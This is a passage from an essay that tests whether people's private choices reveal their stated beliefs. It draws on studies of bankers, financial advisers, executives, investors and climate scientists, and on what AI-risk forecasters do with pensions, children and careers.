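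This is the best evidence that undated fears of catastrophe affect how ordinary people handle money, but it is still a correlation. A gloomy or impulsive person might both expect war and save little, and the survey's psychological questions may not have fully measured those traits. People who had saved nothing might also have used the threat of war as an excuse. These explanations are hard to rule out because nobody could assign fear of nuclear war at random. The studies do make it harder to argue that such beliefs never influence saving. But a tendency across thousands of people is weak evidence about any one of them, and many of the frightened Americans must have kept saving.

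### AI worries and plans to save

A recent American survey shows that worry about AI can affect saving even when the worry isn't about extinction. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026) uses workers' answers from December 2024 and December 2025. In the second survey, about 10% feared losing their own jobs to AI.

In the survey, workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after allowing for age, income and other differences. Standard theory, like the saving model, suggests the opposite, that people who fear for their jobs should save more while they still have a salary. The brief suggests that some of the worried workers may already have been short of money or expected to be soon. In 2025,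 35% of workers who could no longer afford the same goods as a year earlier expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could.

These are plans, and the research on intentions suggests that many of the workers won't carry them out. The survey also didn't ask about catastrophe, so it can't show how fear of extinction affects saving. But it complicates the critics' test, because someone who worries about AI and saves less may be reacting to rent and grocery prices. So a forecaster's shrinking savings are weak evidence that they believe their estimate, unless we also know how their income and expenses have changed.

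## What finance professionals do with their own money

Economists can observe finance professionals' private choices in far more detail than anyone has observed those of AI researchers. Public records show when a banker bought a house, and brokers' files show every trade an adviser made. Money also stays useful in the outcomes these professionals might fear, such as a market crash, so the problem of worthless payouts hardly arises. Several studies have used such records to test whether professionals believed in what they said or sold.

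### Mortgage bankers and the housing crash

After American house prices collapsed, many people assumed that Wall Street had seen the crash coming and kept selling mortgage investments anyway. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by tracing bankers' own home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. They drew 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, the business of bundling home loans into investments, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. For comparison, they traced the home purchases and sales of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law.

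A manager who expected a crash should have sold property, or at least not bought more. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners. "Bought" means buying an additional home or moving to a more expensive one, and "sold" means selling a home without replacing it.

| Year | Managers bought | Analysts bought | Lawyers bought | Managers sold | Analysts sold | Lawyers sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
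| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 2008 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

In 2005, near the peak, the managers bought much more housing than the analysts and sold less. The gap in buying was larger in Southern California than in New York, which had a smaller boom and bust. Managers whose firms issued mortgage securities also did worse on their own homes than managers whose firms bought them, although critics suspect the issuers most of having known about the bubble.

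The managers might have bought houses simply because they were getting rich. Among those who bought, average income was 37% higher in 2004–2006 than in the four years before, compared with 16% for the analysts. But anyone who foresaw the crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, so they should have bought homes that were cheaper relative to their income. The average price rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, about as much as among the analysts. The managers also didn't borrow a larger share of the price, so they weren't shifting more of the risk to their banks. Their higher sales in 2008 seem to have come mainly from managers who had lost their jobs, so they are weak evidence of foresight.

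The purchases are better evidence than the lack of sales. Moving is expensive and nobody can time a crash exactly, so even a worried banker might have kept their home, but buying a second home takes effort. A manager who saw the crash coming would also have expected to need money most when the house lost its value, which was an extra reason not to buy (in the terms used for bets, λ was above 1).

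Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' whole finances, so some managers may have bet against housing in other ways, though this was difficult and costly. The managers' choices about their own homes are also evidence only of what they thought about house prices in general. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people in the business called particular mortgage investments garbage, but the people who wrote them could still have expected house prices to rise.

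Marginal Revolution's *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs, not moral hazard* (2014) treats the study as a choice between two explanations, mistaken beliefs and bad incentives. The published article is more cautious, because bad incentives can also distort beliefs. Bankers may have come to expect rising house prices because their pay depended on them. Their own house purchases are good evidence that most of them weren't secretly expecting a crash, but can't show why they were so confident.

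### Advisers who follow their own advice

Many financial advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell, so critics suspect them of recommending expensive funds that they know to be poor investments. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018; final version 2021) compared the portfolios of 3,276 Canadian advisers with those of their 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

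The advisers invested almost exactly as their clients did. Clients held 1.5% of their money in cheap funds that track the market, and advisers held 1.2%. The clients' funds charged an average of 2.36% a year, and the advisers' charged 2.43%. Both groups tended to buy funds that had recently done well. After fees, both earned about three percentage points a year less than comparable market benchmarks, even counting the commissions that advisers earned on their own purchases.

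Advisers do not seem to own bad funds just to persuade clients to buy them, because those who left the business kept making similar choices. More than 400 advisers left during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They still chose actively managed funds, and their funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same type. Advisers with large personal portfolios had the most to lose from investing for show, but they invested more like their clients than other advisers did. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were even more expensive on average. Linnainmaa and colleagues calculate that advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients.

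This is strong evidence that most of these advisers were sincere. Inertia can't explain the result, because they replaced about half of their ordinary holdings every year. Their belief cost them money, as it did Camping's followers. The result may not hold for other countries, and some advisers may have put commissions first.

Professionals' private conduct is sometimes evidence of bad faith. As Linnainmaa and colleagues recount, Levitt and Syverson found that real estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. Agents who advise a client to take a quick offer evidently don't follow that advice themselves. This suggests bad faith because the agent and the client want the same thing from a sale, and the agent knows how to get it.

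### Finance professors and the efficient market

A market is "efficient" if prices already reflect the available information, so that nobody can reliably use that information to beat the market. Someone who believes this should normally buy a broad fund and hold it. For *Confidence, opinions of market efficiency, and investment behavior of finance professors*, Doran, Peterson and Wright (2010) sent a survey to more than 4,000 American finance professors. Twice as many respondents invested passively as actively, but their opinions about efficiency were "almost entirely unrelated to their trading behavior". Confidence in their own ability to beat the market did predict active trading.

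CXO Advisory's *Do Finance Professors Believe in Market Efficiency?* gives more detail from a 2007 draft, which used 642 responses.

| View of the market | Tries to beat it | Doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepts that it is efficient | 10% | 27% |
| Generally rejects this | 15% | 12% |

The other 36% took no clear position on one or both questions. Among professors who accepted market efficiency, 27% tried to beat the market, compared with 56% of those who rejected it. So opinion and conduct seem related among professors with definite views. The published conclusion may look starker partly because it also covers those without definite views.

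About 22% of the professors invest in ways that conflict with their opinions, but over half of these think the market can be beaten and don't try. That is reasonable if they doubt their own ability to beat it. According to Newswise's *study reveals personal investing behavior of the pros*, only 7% of respondents thought they could beat the market if they had the time. The 10% who accept that the market is efficient and still try to beat it are harder to justify, though some may do it for fun with small sums. The survey relied on what professors said about their investing, so it can't show how much money was involved.

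The professors' confidence in themselves affected how they invested more than their theory of markets did, so a critic who asked only about the theory would have misread them. Experience probably matters too. About 70% of the professors had never bought or sold an option, so it is hardly suspicious that an AI researcher hasn't bought the put options Cowen recommends.

### Executives who hold on to their options

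In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004, final version 2005), Malmendier and Tate used executives' private financial choices to measure a belief that executives have good reason to exaggerate in public. Malmendier explained why in *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, published by Stanford Graduate School of Business: "What the CEO does with his own money is really the telling indicator".

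Companies often pay chief executives partly in options to buy shares at a fixed price, typically within ten years. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares have risen to $30, the executive can make $20 a share by using the option now, or can wait for a higher price and risk losing the gain. An outside investor could take that risk more easily, because an executive's job and much of their wealth already depend on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore take the money early, and one who waits presumably expects the shares to keep rising.

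Malmendier and Tate applied three versions of this idea to the heads of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994.

| Sign of overconfidence | Executives considered | Executives who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an option until the last year of its life | 661 | 85 (13%) |
| At least twice, kept a whole option grant past its fifth year with the shares 67% or more above the fixed price | 113 | 58 (51%) |
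| Bought company shares on balance in more years than they sold, over five years | 158 | 97 (61%) |

Inside information doesn't seem to explain the waiting either, since executives who waited did no better on average than if they had cashed in and bought a broad share index. Nor does procrastination seem to explain it. Procrastinators should have left their other holdings alone too, yet more than 68% of those who kept an option to its last year had made other trades in the two years before. The inferred belief also helped to predict how the executives' companies invested. Their spending on plant and equipment rose and fell more closely with the cash available, as we would expect if the executives thought the company's shares were too cheap to sell to outsiders.

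That second prediction makes the study more convincing, because a critic can explain away any single choice. But the measures are rough. The correlation between the first two signs in the table is only 0.25, and between the last two it is 0.06. Malmendier and Tate conclude that all three capture the same trait, but that is hard to accept when the second correlation is so close to zero. The 67% cutoff also assumes that executives have a particular level of caution (γ = 3) and about two-thirds of their wealth in the company. If they had half their wealth in the company, the cutoff would be 100%. So some executives who look overconfident may instead be less cautious or have more money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate answer that a greater appetite for risk wouldn't explain how these executives ran their companies.

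### How weakly portfolios follow expectations

These studies infer beliefs from conduct, but *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) compares the two directly. The fund company Vanguard asked clients every two months what return they expected from American shares, and linked the answers to their accounts. The 2020 version of the study uses 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

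Investors who expected higher returns held only slightly more in shares. Each extra percentage point of expected return over the next year went with an extra 0.7 percentage points of the portfolio in shares. Under the standard formula given earlier for dividing savings between shares and bonds, with σ at 20%, the increase should be 12.5 points for someone with γ = 2 and 6.25 points for a more cautious person with γ = 4.

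Suppose one investor expects shares to return 9% and another expects 4%. On average, the first will hold 3.5 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares, for example 68% against 64.5%. An observer who saw only the portfolios and worked backward using the formula with γ = 2 would conclude that the investors' expectations differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, when they actually differ by five points.

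Giglio and colleagues tested whether the relation is weak because careless answers add random error to the reported expectations, and found that this isn't the main reason. The relation was stronger among investors who were wealthier, paid more attention to their accounts, traded more often or were more confident in their answers. It was also stronger in retirement accounts, where selling shares isn't taxed. For attentive, active and confident investors with tax-favored accounts, the response was about three times the average. Giglio and colleagues describe this as close to what the standard models predict, although three times the average of 0.7 is still only about two points.

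A change in someone's expectations also did little to predict when they would trade. When they did trade, their expectations helped predict whether they bought or sold shares, and how much. Investments that a person hasn't touched since becoming worried are therefore very weak evidence of what they believe, and a recent rearrangement is better evidence.

The answers were stable. Lasting differences between people, some always optimistic and others always gloomy, accounted for between 40% and 60% of all the variation. If respondents had made up a number each time, their answers would have varied much more. Vanguard's clients also had no obvious reason to lie about the stock market. They seem to have been sincere and to have held lasting opinions, but their portfolios barely reflected those opinions. This is the most useful comparison for judging AI forecasters, because a critic who expects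 a forecaster's savings to follow the model's predictions is demanding more consistency than wealthy investors show even when their beliefs are about investments.

### Whether stated expectations already include fear

Economists have also suggested that puzzling survey answers don't reflect people's plain expectations. People may give more weight to outcomes in which money would be especially valuable to them, as they would when betting.

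Suppose an investor thinks shares are equally likely to rise 20% or fall 10%, while a safe bond pays 1%. On those estimates, the expected return on shares is 5%. But if a dollar is worth about 1.7 times as much to the investor after a fall, the odds at which they would bet imply a 63% chance of a fall. At those odds, the expected return on shares is 0.63 × (−10%) + 0.37 × 20%, or about 1%, the same as the bond. The returns match because, once an investor has adjusted fully for risk, every asset they are content to hold has the same expected return.

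If people reported risk-adjusted expectations, their forecasts of share returns would match the interest rate on safe assets. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021), in *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?*, found that the forecasts are reliably much higher. They also tested whether people who are unsure of the odds deliberately report a gloomy figure. That would make survey forecasts always too pessimistic, but Adam and colleagues found that they are often too optimistic.

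The results are good evidence that investors' answers aren't just betting odds. They help less with AI catastrophe, because no interest rate shows what a risk-adjusted answer would be. Anyone who puts extinction at 10% is clearly not reporting betting odds, which would be 0%. But they could be letting the horror of the outcome raise their estimate. Someone who counted catastrophe four times as heavily as survival would say 10% while believing only about 2.7%. Their behavior might then look inconsistent with the 10% they stated because it fits what they believe, even though they never meant to mislead anyone.

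### When private conduct is informative

People's behavior reveals most about their beliefs when they make choices often. An executive may hold one stock option too long because of a tax bill or a divorce, but such explanations become less likely each time the executive does it again. The Canadian advisers traded so often that their purchases were very unlikely to all be oversights. An automatic pension contribution, however, reflects a single choice, possibly made years before the person formed any view about AI.

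For behavior to test a belief, the observer and the person must also agree on which choice the belief supports. Someone who expects house prices to fall has a clear reason not to buy a second house. A professor's view of market efficiency doesn't settle how that professor should invest, because the professor might still have unusual skill. A high estimate of AI catastrophe is even harder to check against behavior, since it can justify saving either less or more.

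Finally, the observer needs a large comparison group. Without the analysts, nobody could tell whether 12 purchases per 100 homeowners was a lot for well-paid people in 2005. Even with 400 people in each group, the raw difference between 12.1 and 7.0 purchases was only borderline statistically significant. It became clear after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and the number of homes people already owned. A group of 59, the number of safety leaders surveyed in 2026, would have been far too small to show the difference.

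## What climate scientists do about their own warnings

A financial adviser who buys a bad fund loses their own money, so the purchase is strong evidence of what the adviser believes. Climate scientists warn about a harm that everyone shares and that no one person can noticeably change. In that respect they are more like people who forecast AI catastrophe, and they face a similar charge of not living by what they say.

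Climate scientists can respond to the danger by cutting their own emissions or by protecting themselves from the effects. In a world of eight billion people, a scientist who emits ten times as much as the average person produces about one part in 800 million of all emissions. Stopping altogether would make that scientist's own future no safer, whether they thought dangerous warming was 20% likely or certain. Cutting emissions therefore mainly tests willingness to contribute to a shared goal. Whether a scientist buys a house on a low-lying coast is a better test of belief, because the buyer bears the loss if the sea rises.

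### How much climate researchers fly

Most accusations of hypocrisy concern the first kind of conduct, particularly flying. Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues surveyed 1,408 academics in August 2017 for *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020). They emailed about 10,000 people at 30 universities and also recruited through a network of environmental scientists. They compared 219 respondents who worked mainly on climate change or sustainability with about 830 who didn't work on it at all.

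The study first reported that climate researchers typically took five work flights a year and other academics four. *Climate experts want flights for me, but not for thee* (spiked, 2020) repeated those numbers the day after the university announced the study. In *Corrigendum to “Use of aviation by climate change researchers”*, Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues (2021) corrected the numbers to two or three flights for climate researchers and two for other academics. The table uses the corrected figures.

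| | Climate researchers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work flights a year | 2–3 | 2 |
| Typical personal flights a year | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Do fieldwork | 65% | 41% |
| Pay to offset at least some work flights | 44% | 26% |
| Took other transport for work in the past year because of emissions | 38% | 17% |
| Skipped a work event in the past year because of emissions | 29% | 5% |

Climate researchers flew more for work, and fieldwork explained only part of the difference. But they were also about six times as likely to have skipped an event because of the emissions. Both can be true if their jobs give them more reasons to fly. The last three rows contradict the idea that climate researchers care less about emissions than historians and chemists do, which the totals alone would suggest. But those rows rely on people's accounts of their own motives, and climate researchers have more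 reason to give a flattering answer.

Whitmarsh and colleagues also tested what predicts the number of work flights. On a common scale, the coefficient was 0.42 for being a professor, 0.36 for the number of personal flights and −0.02 for worry about climate change, which is indistinguishable from zero. This probably understates the effect of worry, because the analysis holds personal flights constant and worried people may fly less both for work and on vacation. Even so, the number of flights someone takes seems to be a much better guide to their rank than to how worried they are.

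### Lifestyle changes and advocacy

Fabian Dablander and colleagues asked about a wider range of behavior. They emailed more than 250,000 academics and received 9,220 answers from 115 countries. According to the University of Amsterdam (2024), 84% of respondents thought significant changes in personal behavior were necessary, and 69% said they already drove less, 51% flew less and 39% ate a more plant-based diet. Fewer than 4% of the people contacted replied. Those already active on climate were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares among academics could be much lower.

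Comparing climate researchers with other academics in the same sample is more useful. *Climate Actions by Climate and Non-Climate Researchers* (2024) found that climate researchers reported considerably more advocacy and activism, but differed less in lifestyle. *Actions speak louder than words* quotes Dablander's work as finding that they took part in twice as many civic actions on average. We would expect this pattern from people who believe the warning and know that their own emissions are a tiny share of the total. A law can cut the emissions of millions of people, so even a small chance of influencing one may do more good than giving up meat. Advocacy is also easier for people whose job already involves writing and speaking about the subject, so the gap in advocacy doesn't reflect belief alone.

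Scientists' actions also depend on which remedy they expect to work. Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026) describes a later analysis of the survey, in which scientists who thought technology could solve the problem were 18% less likely to have made major lifestyle changes and 23% less likely to sign petitions or demonstrate. They may have been just as sure as their colleagues that the climate is warming.

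An AI forecaster can use this excuse only for a conditional warning, such as "AI will be catastrophic unless researchers solve certain technical problems." An overall estimate of the risk already includes the chance that researchers will solve them.

### Skeptics who take the bus

Among the general public, people who doubt climate change can report greener behavior than people who worry about it. Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth (2018) followed 600 American adults for a year and sorted them by their answers into "skeptical", "cautiously worried" and "highly concerned" groups. Participants reported how often they recycled, used public transportation, bought environmentally friendly products and carried reusable shopping bags. According to Waste Dive, the skeptics reported doing all of these most often except recycling, which they reported about as often as the highly concerned. Pacific Standard's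 *On Climate Change, a Disconnect Between Attitudes and Behavior* adds that the skeptics opposed policy solutions, which the highly concerned supported.

People drive to work for many reasons, so driving doesn't show that someone who says they believe in climate change is secretly a skeptic. Hardly anyone draws the opposite conclusion about a skeptic who takes the bus, because buses are cheap and people ride them for other reasons too. Skeptics may also prefer voluntary action to regulation, in which case taking the bus is consistent with their politics.

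The result may not generalize, because it rests on four self-reported habits that didn't include flying or diet. In a thesis at the University of Waikato, Ritika Mala used two yearly waves of a survey of 13,918 New Zealanders and found partial support for a link in both directions between believing that climate change is real and how people answered a question about personal action. Belief probably has some effect on green habits, but the effect is too small to infer any one person's beliefs from their habits.

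### Where to live and whether to have children

What scientists do to protect themselves should follow their beliefs more closely. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed the scientists who had written the latest report on the physical science of climate for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the United Nations. Of the 233 authors, 92 replied. Just under half of those said global warming had made them reconsider major life decisions, according to Scientific American's reprint of the article, *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). One of them, Mouhamadou Bamba Sylla, was planning a family house in Senegal far from the sea, on land unlikely to flood.

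In March 2022 the polling company YouGov put some of the same questions to 1,000 Americans.

| | IPCC authors | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Consider global warming a crisis | 88% | 61% |
| Have reconsidered where to live because of it | 41% | 32% |
| Have reconsidered whether to have children because of it | 17% | 18% |
| Take part in climate advocacy | 66% | 25% |

At least two-thirds of the scientists expected to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetimes, compared with a quarter of the Americans. Yet the scientists were no more likely to have reconsidered having children, and only nine percentage points more likely to have reconsidered where to live, a gap that could be due to chance because there were so few of them. These results are no reason to doubt that the IPCC's authors believe in climate change. They come from many countries, and a well-paid professor who lives on high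 ground may expect catastrophe to happen mostly to other people. Someone can also reconsider where to live and decide to stay.

The Guardian asked a larger group, 843 senior IPCC authors, about life decisions they had made, and 360 answered. Mother Jones' *Climate Scientists Ponder* (2024), a reprint of the Guardian's article, reports that 17 of the 97 women (18%) and 7% of the men had chosen to have fewer or no children because of environmental crises.

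Many of these choices served a shared goal rather than self-protection. Most of the women the Guardian interviewed said they hadn't wanted to add to the world's population, though some also feared for the child. Someone who remains childless to limit population growth needn't expect a disaster in the child's lifetime, so an observer can't tell how much danger people expect from how many children they have.

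Two-thirds of the scientists were over 50, and most of the women interviewed had made their decisions about children decades ago. Lisa Schipper, who studies climate vulnerability at the University of Bonn, had a daughter in 2013, when she was more hopeful about cutting emissions. She says she is only now starting to panic about her child's future. Her decision was consistent with what she believed when she made it. An AI researcher whose children were born before the researcher became worried could make the same defense.

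### Sea-level risk in house prices

House prices might show whether buyers believe the forecasts, but the evidence on whether markets account for climate risk is mixed. Schlenker and Taylor (2019), in *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, cite Bernstein and colleagues, who found that property and municipal bond prices reflect rising seas, and Hong and colleagues, who found that share prices react too little to predictable climate trends.

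Even a firm belief that the sea will eventually make a house useless should lower its price only modestly. Suppose a buyer is certain this will happen in 60 years and discounts future benefits at 4% a year. The years after that account for e^(−0.04 × 60), or about 9%, of what the house would otherwise be worth, so the buyer should pay about 9% less. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should pay about 4.5% less. An extra bathroom or a better view could hide that difference, so a researcher has to compare many similar houses to find it. Buyers who mean to sell within ten years may not ask for any discount, because they care only about what the next buyer will believe.

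A scientist who buys a beach house is therefore not necessarily a hypocrite. If the scientist expects the house to last 60 years and loves the beach, 9% may be acceptable.

### James Annan's bets

Bets on climate avoid most of the difficulties of an end-of-the-world bet, because both sides can still spend money in a warmer world. In 2004 the meteorologist Richard Lindzen, a critic of mainstream climate science, said he was willing to bet that the climate would cool over the next 20 years. James Annan, a British climate modeler, tried to arrange the bet. According to Annan, quoted from *Nature* in *Climate bets* (2018), Lindzen wanted to receive $10,000 if temperatures fell and pay only $200 if they rose.

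At those odds, Lindzen would expect to break even if he gave cooling a 2% chance. He may have thought cooling was more likely than that and asked for a better deal than he needed. But his refusal to bet at equal stakes is stronger evidence of his beliefs than an AI pessimist's refusal would be, because the pessimist can object that the winnings would be useless after a catastrophe. Lindzen and the other skeptics who turned Annan down had no such reason. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* reports seven prominent refusals in all.

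In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, accepted a $10,000 bet with Annan, who predicted that 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003. They agreed to settle it using American government temperature data (DeSmog, *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out*, 2017). Annan won easily, but more than two years later the physicists hadn't paid or even answered emails about the bet, according to RealClimate (2021).

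Mashnich and Bashkirtsev's default weakens their bet as evidence of what they believed, because a person who doesn't intend to pay can accept any bet. Nobody knows whether they planned to default from the start or changed their minds after losing. A deposit with a third party would have been stronger evidence. Vasco Grilo faced the same risk of default when he sent €10,000 to an AI pessimist's cause.

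The economist Chris Hope also joined Annan in betting that 2015 would be hotter than 2008, and said the result made him £1,334 richer (dana1981, 2016, *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming*). Annan later joined a bet against the climate writer Joe Romm, who expected the Arctic to lose essentially all its summer ice sooner than Annan's side did. Annan's side won but had not been paid by early 2021. Annan bet against an alarming forecast as well as a complacent one, which is good evidence that he was following his own estimates and not just supporting a cause.

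All these bets were about temperature or ice, so none of them tested whether the bettors thought warming would be a disaster. Similarly, a bet on economic growth doesn't test someone's estimate of AI catastrophe.

### The price of a hot July

Companies have bet far more on warming than scientists have. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sells contracts whose value depends on the weather in particular American cities. A day that averages 85°F counts as 20 "cooling degree days", because it is 20 degrees above 65°F. The exchange adds these up over a month and pays $20 for each. If someone buys a July contract at 300 and the month's total is 330, they make $600.

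Schlenker and Taylor (2021) analyzed the prices of weather contracts for eight cities from 2001 to 2020. They used prices from about four weeks before each month began, too early to forecast that month's weather, so changes from year to year should reflect what traders think about the climate. Prices for the summer contracts rose by about 2.4 degree days a year, or roughly 50 over the period, which adds about $1,000 to the expected payout. Temperatures rose slightly faster, but the difference was within the margin of error. Where local trends varied, prices followed climate models more closely than they followed past readings at the weather stations.

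Many of the buyers are companies protecting themselves against bad weather, and they may pay more than a contract is worth on average, as people do for insurance. But a steady markup would raise the price by the same amount every year and wouldn't create a trend, so the study is strong evidence that traders expected warming.

These prices are weaker evidence about the more serious warnings. BloombergQuint points out that they reflect expectations only a few weeks ahead, so traders might accept each year's warming and still doubt the extreme forecasts for later in the century. Similarly, contracts that settle monthly on AI performance could show whether investors expect steady progress, but not whether they expect it to end in catastrophe.

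### How a carbon footprint affects trust

Audiences judge scientists by their conduct. Attari, Krantz and Weber studied this in experiments published in 2016 and 2019. Whitmarsh and colleagues summarize the results as showing that people find climate scientists more credible when the scientists reduce their own carbon footprint, and are then more willing to change their own behavior and support climate policy. People also justify their own flights by pointing out that prominent figures haven't cut theirs, and infer from this that the problem can't be very serious.

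These findings show how people reason, but that reasoning is sound only if scientists who fly a lot are less convinced of the danger. In the 2017 survey, worry had almost no relation to flying once other factors were held constant. An audience that hears about a professor's air miles and concludes that the professor isn't worried is therefore probably mistaken.

An audience may also lose trust in a speaker who seems unfair, whatever the speaker believes. If a speaker asks others to give up flying but still flies, listeners can reasonably resent the unfairness and refuse, but it gives them no reason to doubt the forecast of warming.

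The effect on trust can make scientists' conduct weaker evidence of what they believe. When the flight survey came out, Kevin Anderson, a professor of energy and climate, urged academics to change their behavior. He suggested in Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* (2020) that governments and businesses might then take more note of their research. If a small carbon footprint makes people more likely to listen, scientists who want to be heard have a reason to cut their emissions whatever they believe.

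Visible commitment doesn't always persuade people. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about an environmental scientist and a climate protest. The researchers had predicted that support for oil and gas drilling would fall if the scientist endorsed or joined the protest, but it didn't.

### Differences between climate and AI

The climate studies make it much less surprising that worried AI researchers live ordinary lives. IPCC authors are about as sure of their subject as experts ever are, yet most haven't made major changes to their lives because of it. They differ most from other people in their advocacy, so critics should look at AI forecasters' work and campaigning before their retirement savings.

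Climate scientists who fly can be accused of hypocrisy because they add a little to the harm they warn about. That charge applies poorly to AI researchers who pay into a pension or have a baby, since neither makes AI any more dangerous. A closer parallel is someone who warns about advanced AI and helps to build it. Even then, their conduct might show only that they think their own contribution is small or that someone else would do the work.

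Climate scientists and AI forecasters differ even more in how they can protect themselves. A scientist who expects floods can move uphill or buy insurance, and has a good reason to save more, since money helps people cope with a hotter world. Someone who expects human extinction can't move away from it and has a reason to save less. An AI forecaster who fears a takeover with survivors might sensibly save more, as the climate scientist would.

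Thermometers have recorded global warming for decades, so people can check whether the planet is warming without knowing how often climate scientists fly. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophe, so people have to rely more on forecasters' judgment and are more tempted to look for clues in how the forecasters live, though those clues are no more reliable than they are for climate.

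## What people who forecast AI catastrophe actually do

No one seems to have collected records of AI forecasters' behavior as good as those on mortgage bankers' houses, or even run a survey like those of climate scientists. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, forum comments and resignation announcements, and most of the people it covers chose to tell an audience what they were doing.

### Retirement savings and family plans

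The best-known examples come from The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the magazine that he doesn't pay into a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, saying he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still here.

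Soares's choice fits his forecast. Hendrycks's reasoning would also apply in a future of abundance, so it is weaker evidence that he fears extinction. Soares had a motive to mention his pension, because he was spending more time raising awareness than doing research and had a book coming out the next month. His story may well be true, and giving up a tax break costs him money if the world survives, but nobody has checked his accounts.

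Less prominent people describe a wider range of behavior in online forums. One person's forecast for powerful AI moved about 20 years closer within a few months. That person still saves for retirement but spends more freely and gives only to groups that work on extinction risks. Another regrets every pension contribution. A listener recalled an alignment researcher saying in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, but several readers replied that they were still paying into theirs. One parent put off having a second child when AI began to look closer.

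Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, gives an unusually full account of his reasons in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He puts the chance of doom at 50% by 2050 and about 40% by the early 2030s. He has children, which he had always wanted, and sees no point in changing when he has them, because children need years to grow up whenever they are born. He spends somewhat more than he otherwise would, but calls this "not a huge shift" because he may still need to retire.

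Shapira's account is consistent with the saving model. If doom always made savings worthless and the danger ended in 2050, his two estimates would justify spending about 4% of his wealth a year instead of 3%. He defines doom as the loss of almost all the value the future could have had. Some people might survive that and still need savings, so even 4% may be too high. When his interviewer complained that nobody lives as though they believed such numbers, Shapira answered that he finds it hard to think of anything drastic he should be doing, and invited suggestions.

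The large expert surveys collect probability estimates but don't cover savings, children or health. Adding a few questions on these subjects would provide better evidence than all these anecdotes. Suppose worried researchers save two percentage points less of their income than unworried ones, and that saving rates typically vary by 15 points from person to person. A survey would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 2023 AI Impacts sample would have been large enough if it divided fairly evenly between worried and unworried researchers.

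Researchers could also use official records. American employers have to report on their pension plans every year, and Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025) covers its 401(k) plan for 2024. These reports give totals for a whole plan, so a researcher could compare average contributions with those at technology companies whose staff have similar ages and pay. The comparison would be rough, because a generous employer contribution can make a 401(k) worthwhile even for someone who plans to withdraw the money early, and because totals don't show whether worried employees save less than their colleagues.

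### Careers, donations and forfeited shares

Climate scientists differed from other people more in their advocacy than in their private lives, and many AI forecasters have likewise changed their work. A career change is good evidence that someone takes the danger seriously if they give something up to make it, but moving from a university to the safety team of a rich AI company may double a researcher's salary. Donations such as Greg Colbourn's to PauseAI are easier to interpret, because the donor gives up money.

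Jacob Coxon made the most closely watched sacrifice of 2026 when he left the AI industry in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Other researchers have resigned over safety, but Mills presumes that they had already collected their stock.

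Fortune (2026) credited Coxon with backing his stated views with his own money. Because he forfeited his Anthropic shares, he can no longer be accused of profiting if frightening talk raises the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he retains some financial interest.

Coxon presumably left two months before his shares arrived because he thought the work was wrong or wanted people to trust his warning. Fear for his own life can't explain the timing. Even someone who gave extinction a 50% chance by the end of 2030 would see less than a 3% chance of it in those two months, so a person concerned only with himself would have waited. Someone with a 5% estimate could have left for the same reasons as Coxon, so his sacrifice is strong evidence that he is serious but barely helps to identify his estimate.

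His account of other people may be more useful. He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He had worked beside them and had just given up his financial reason to praise one of their employers, but he also wanted the public to take the danger seriously.

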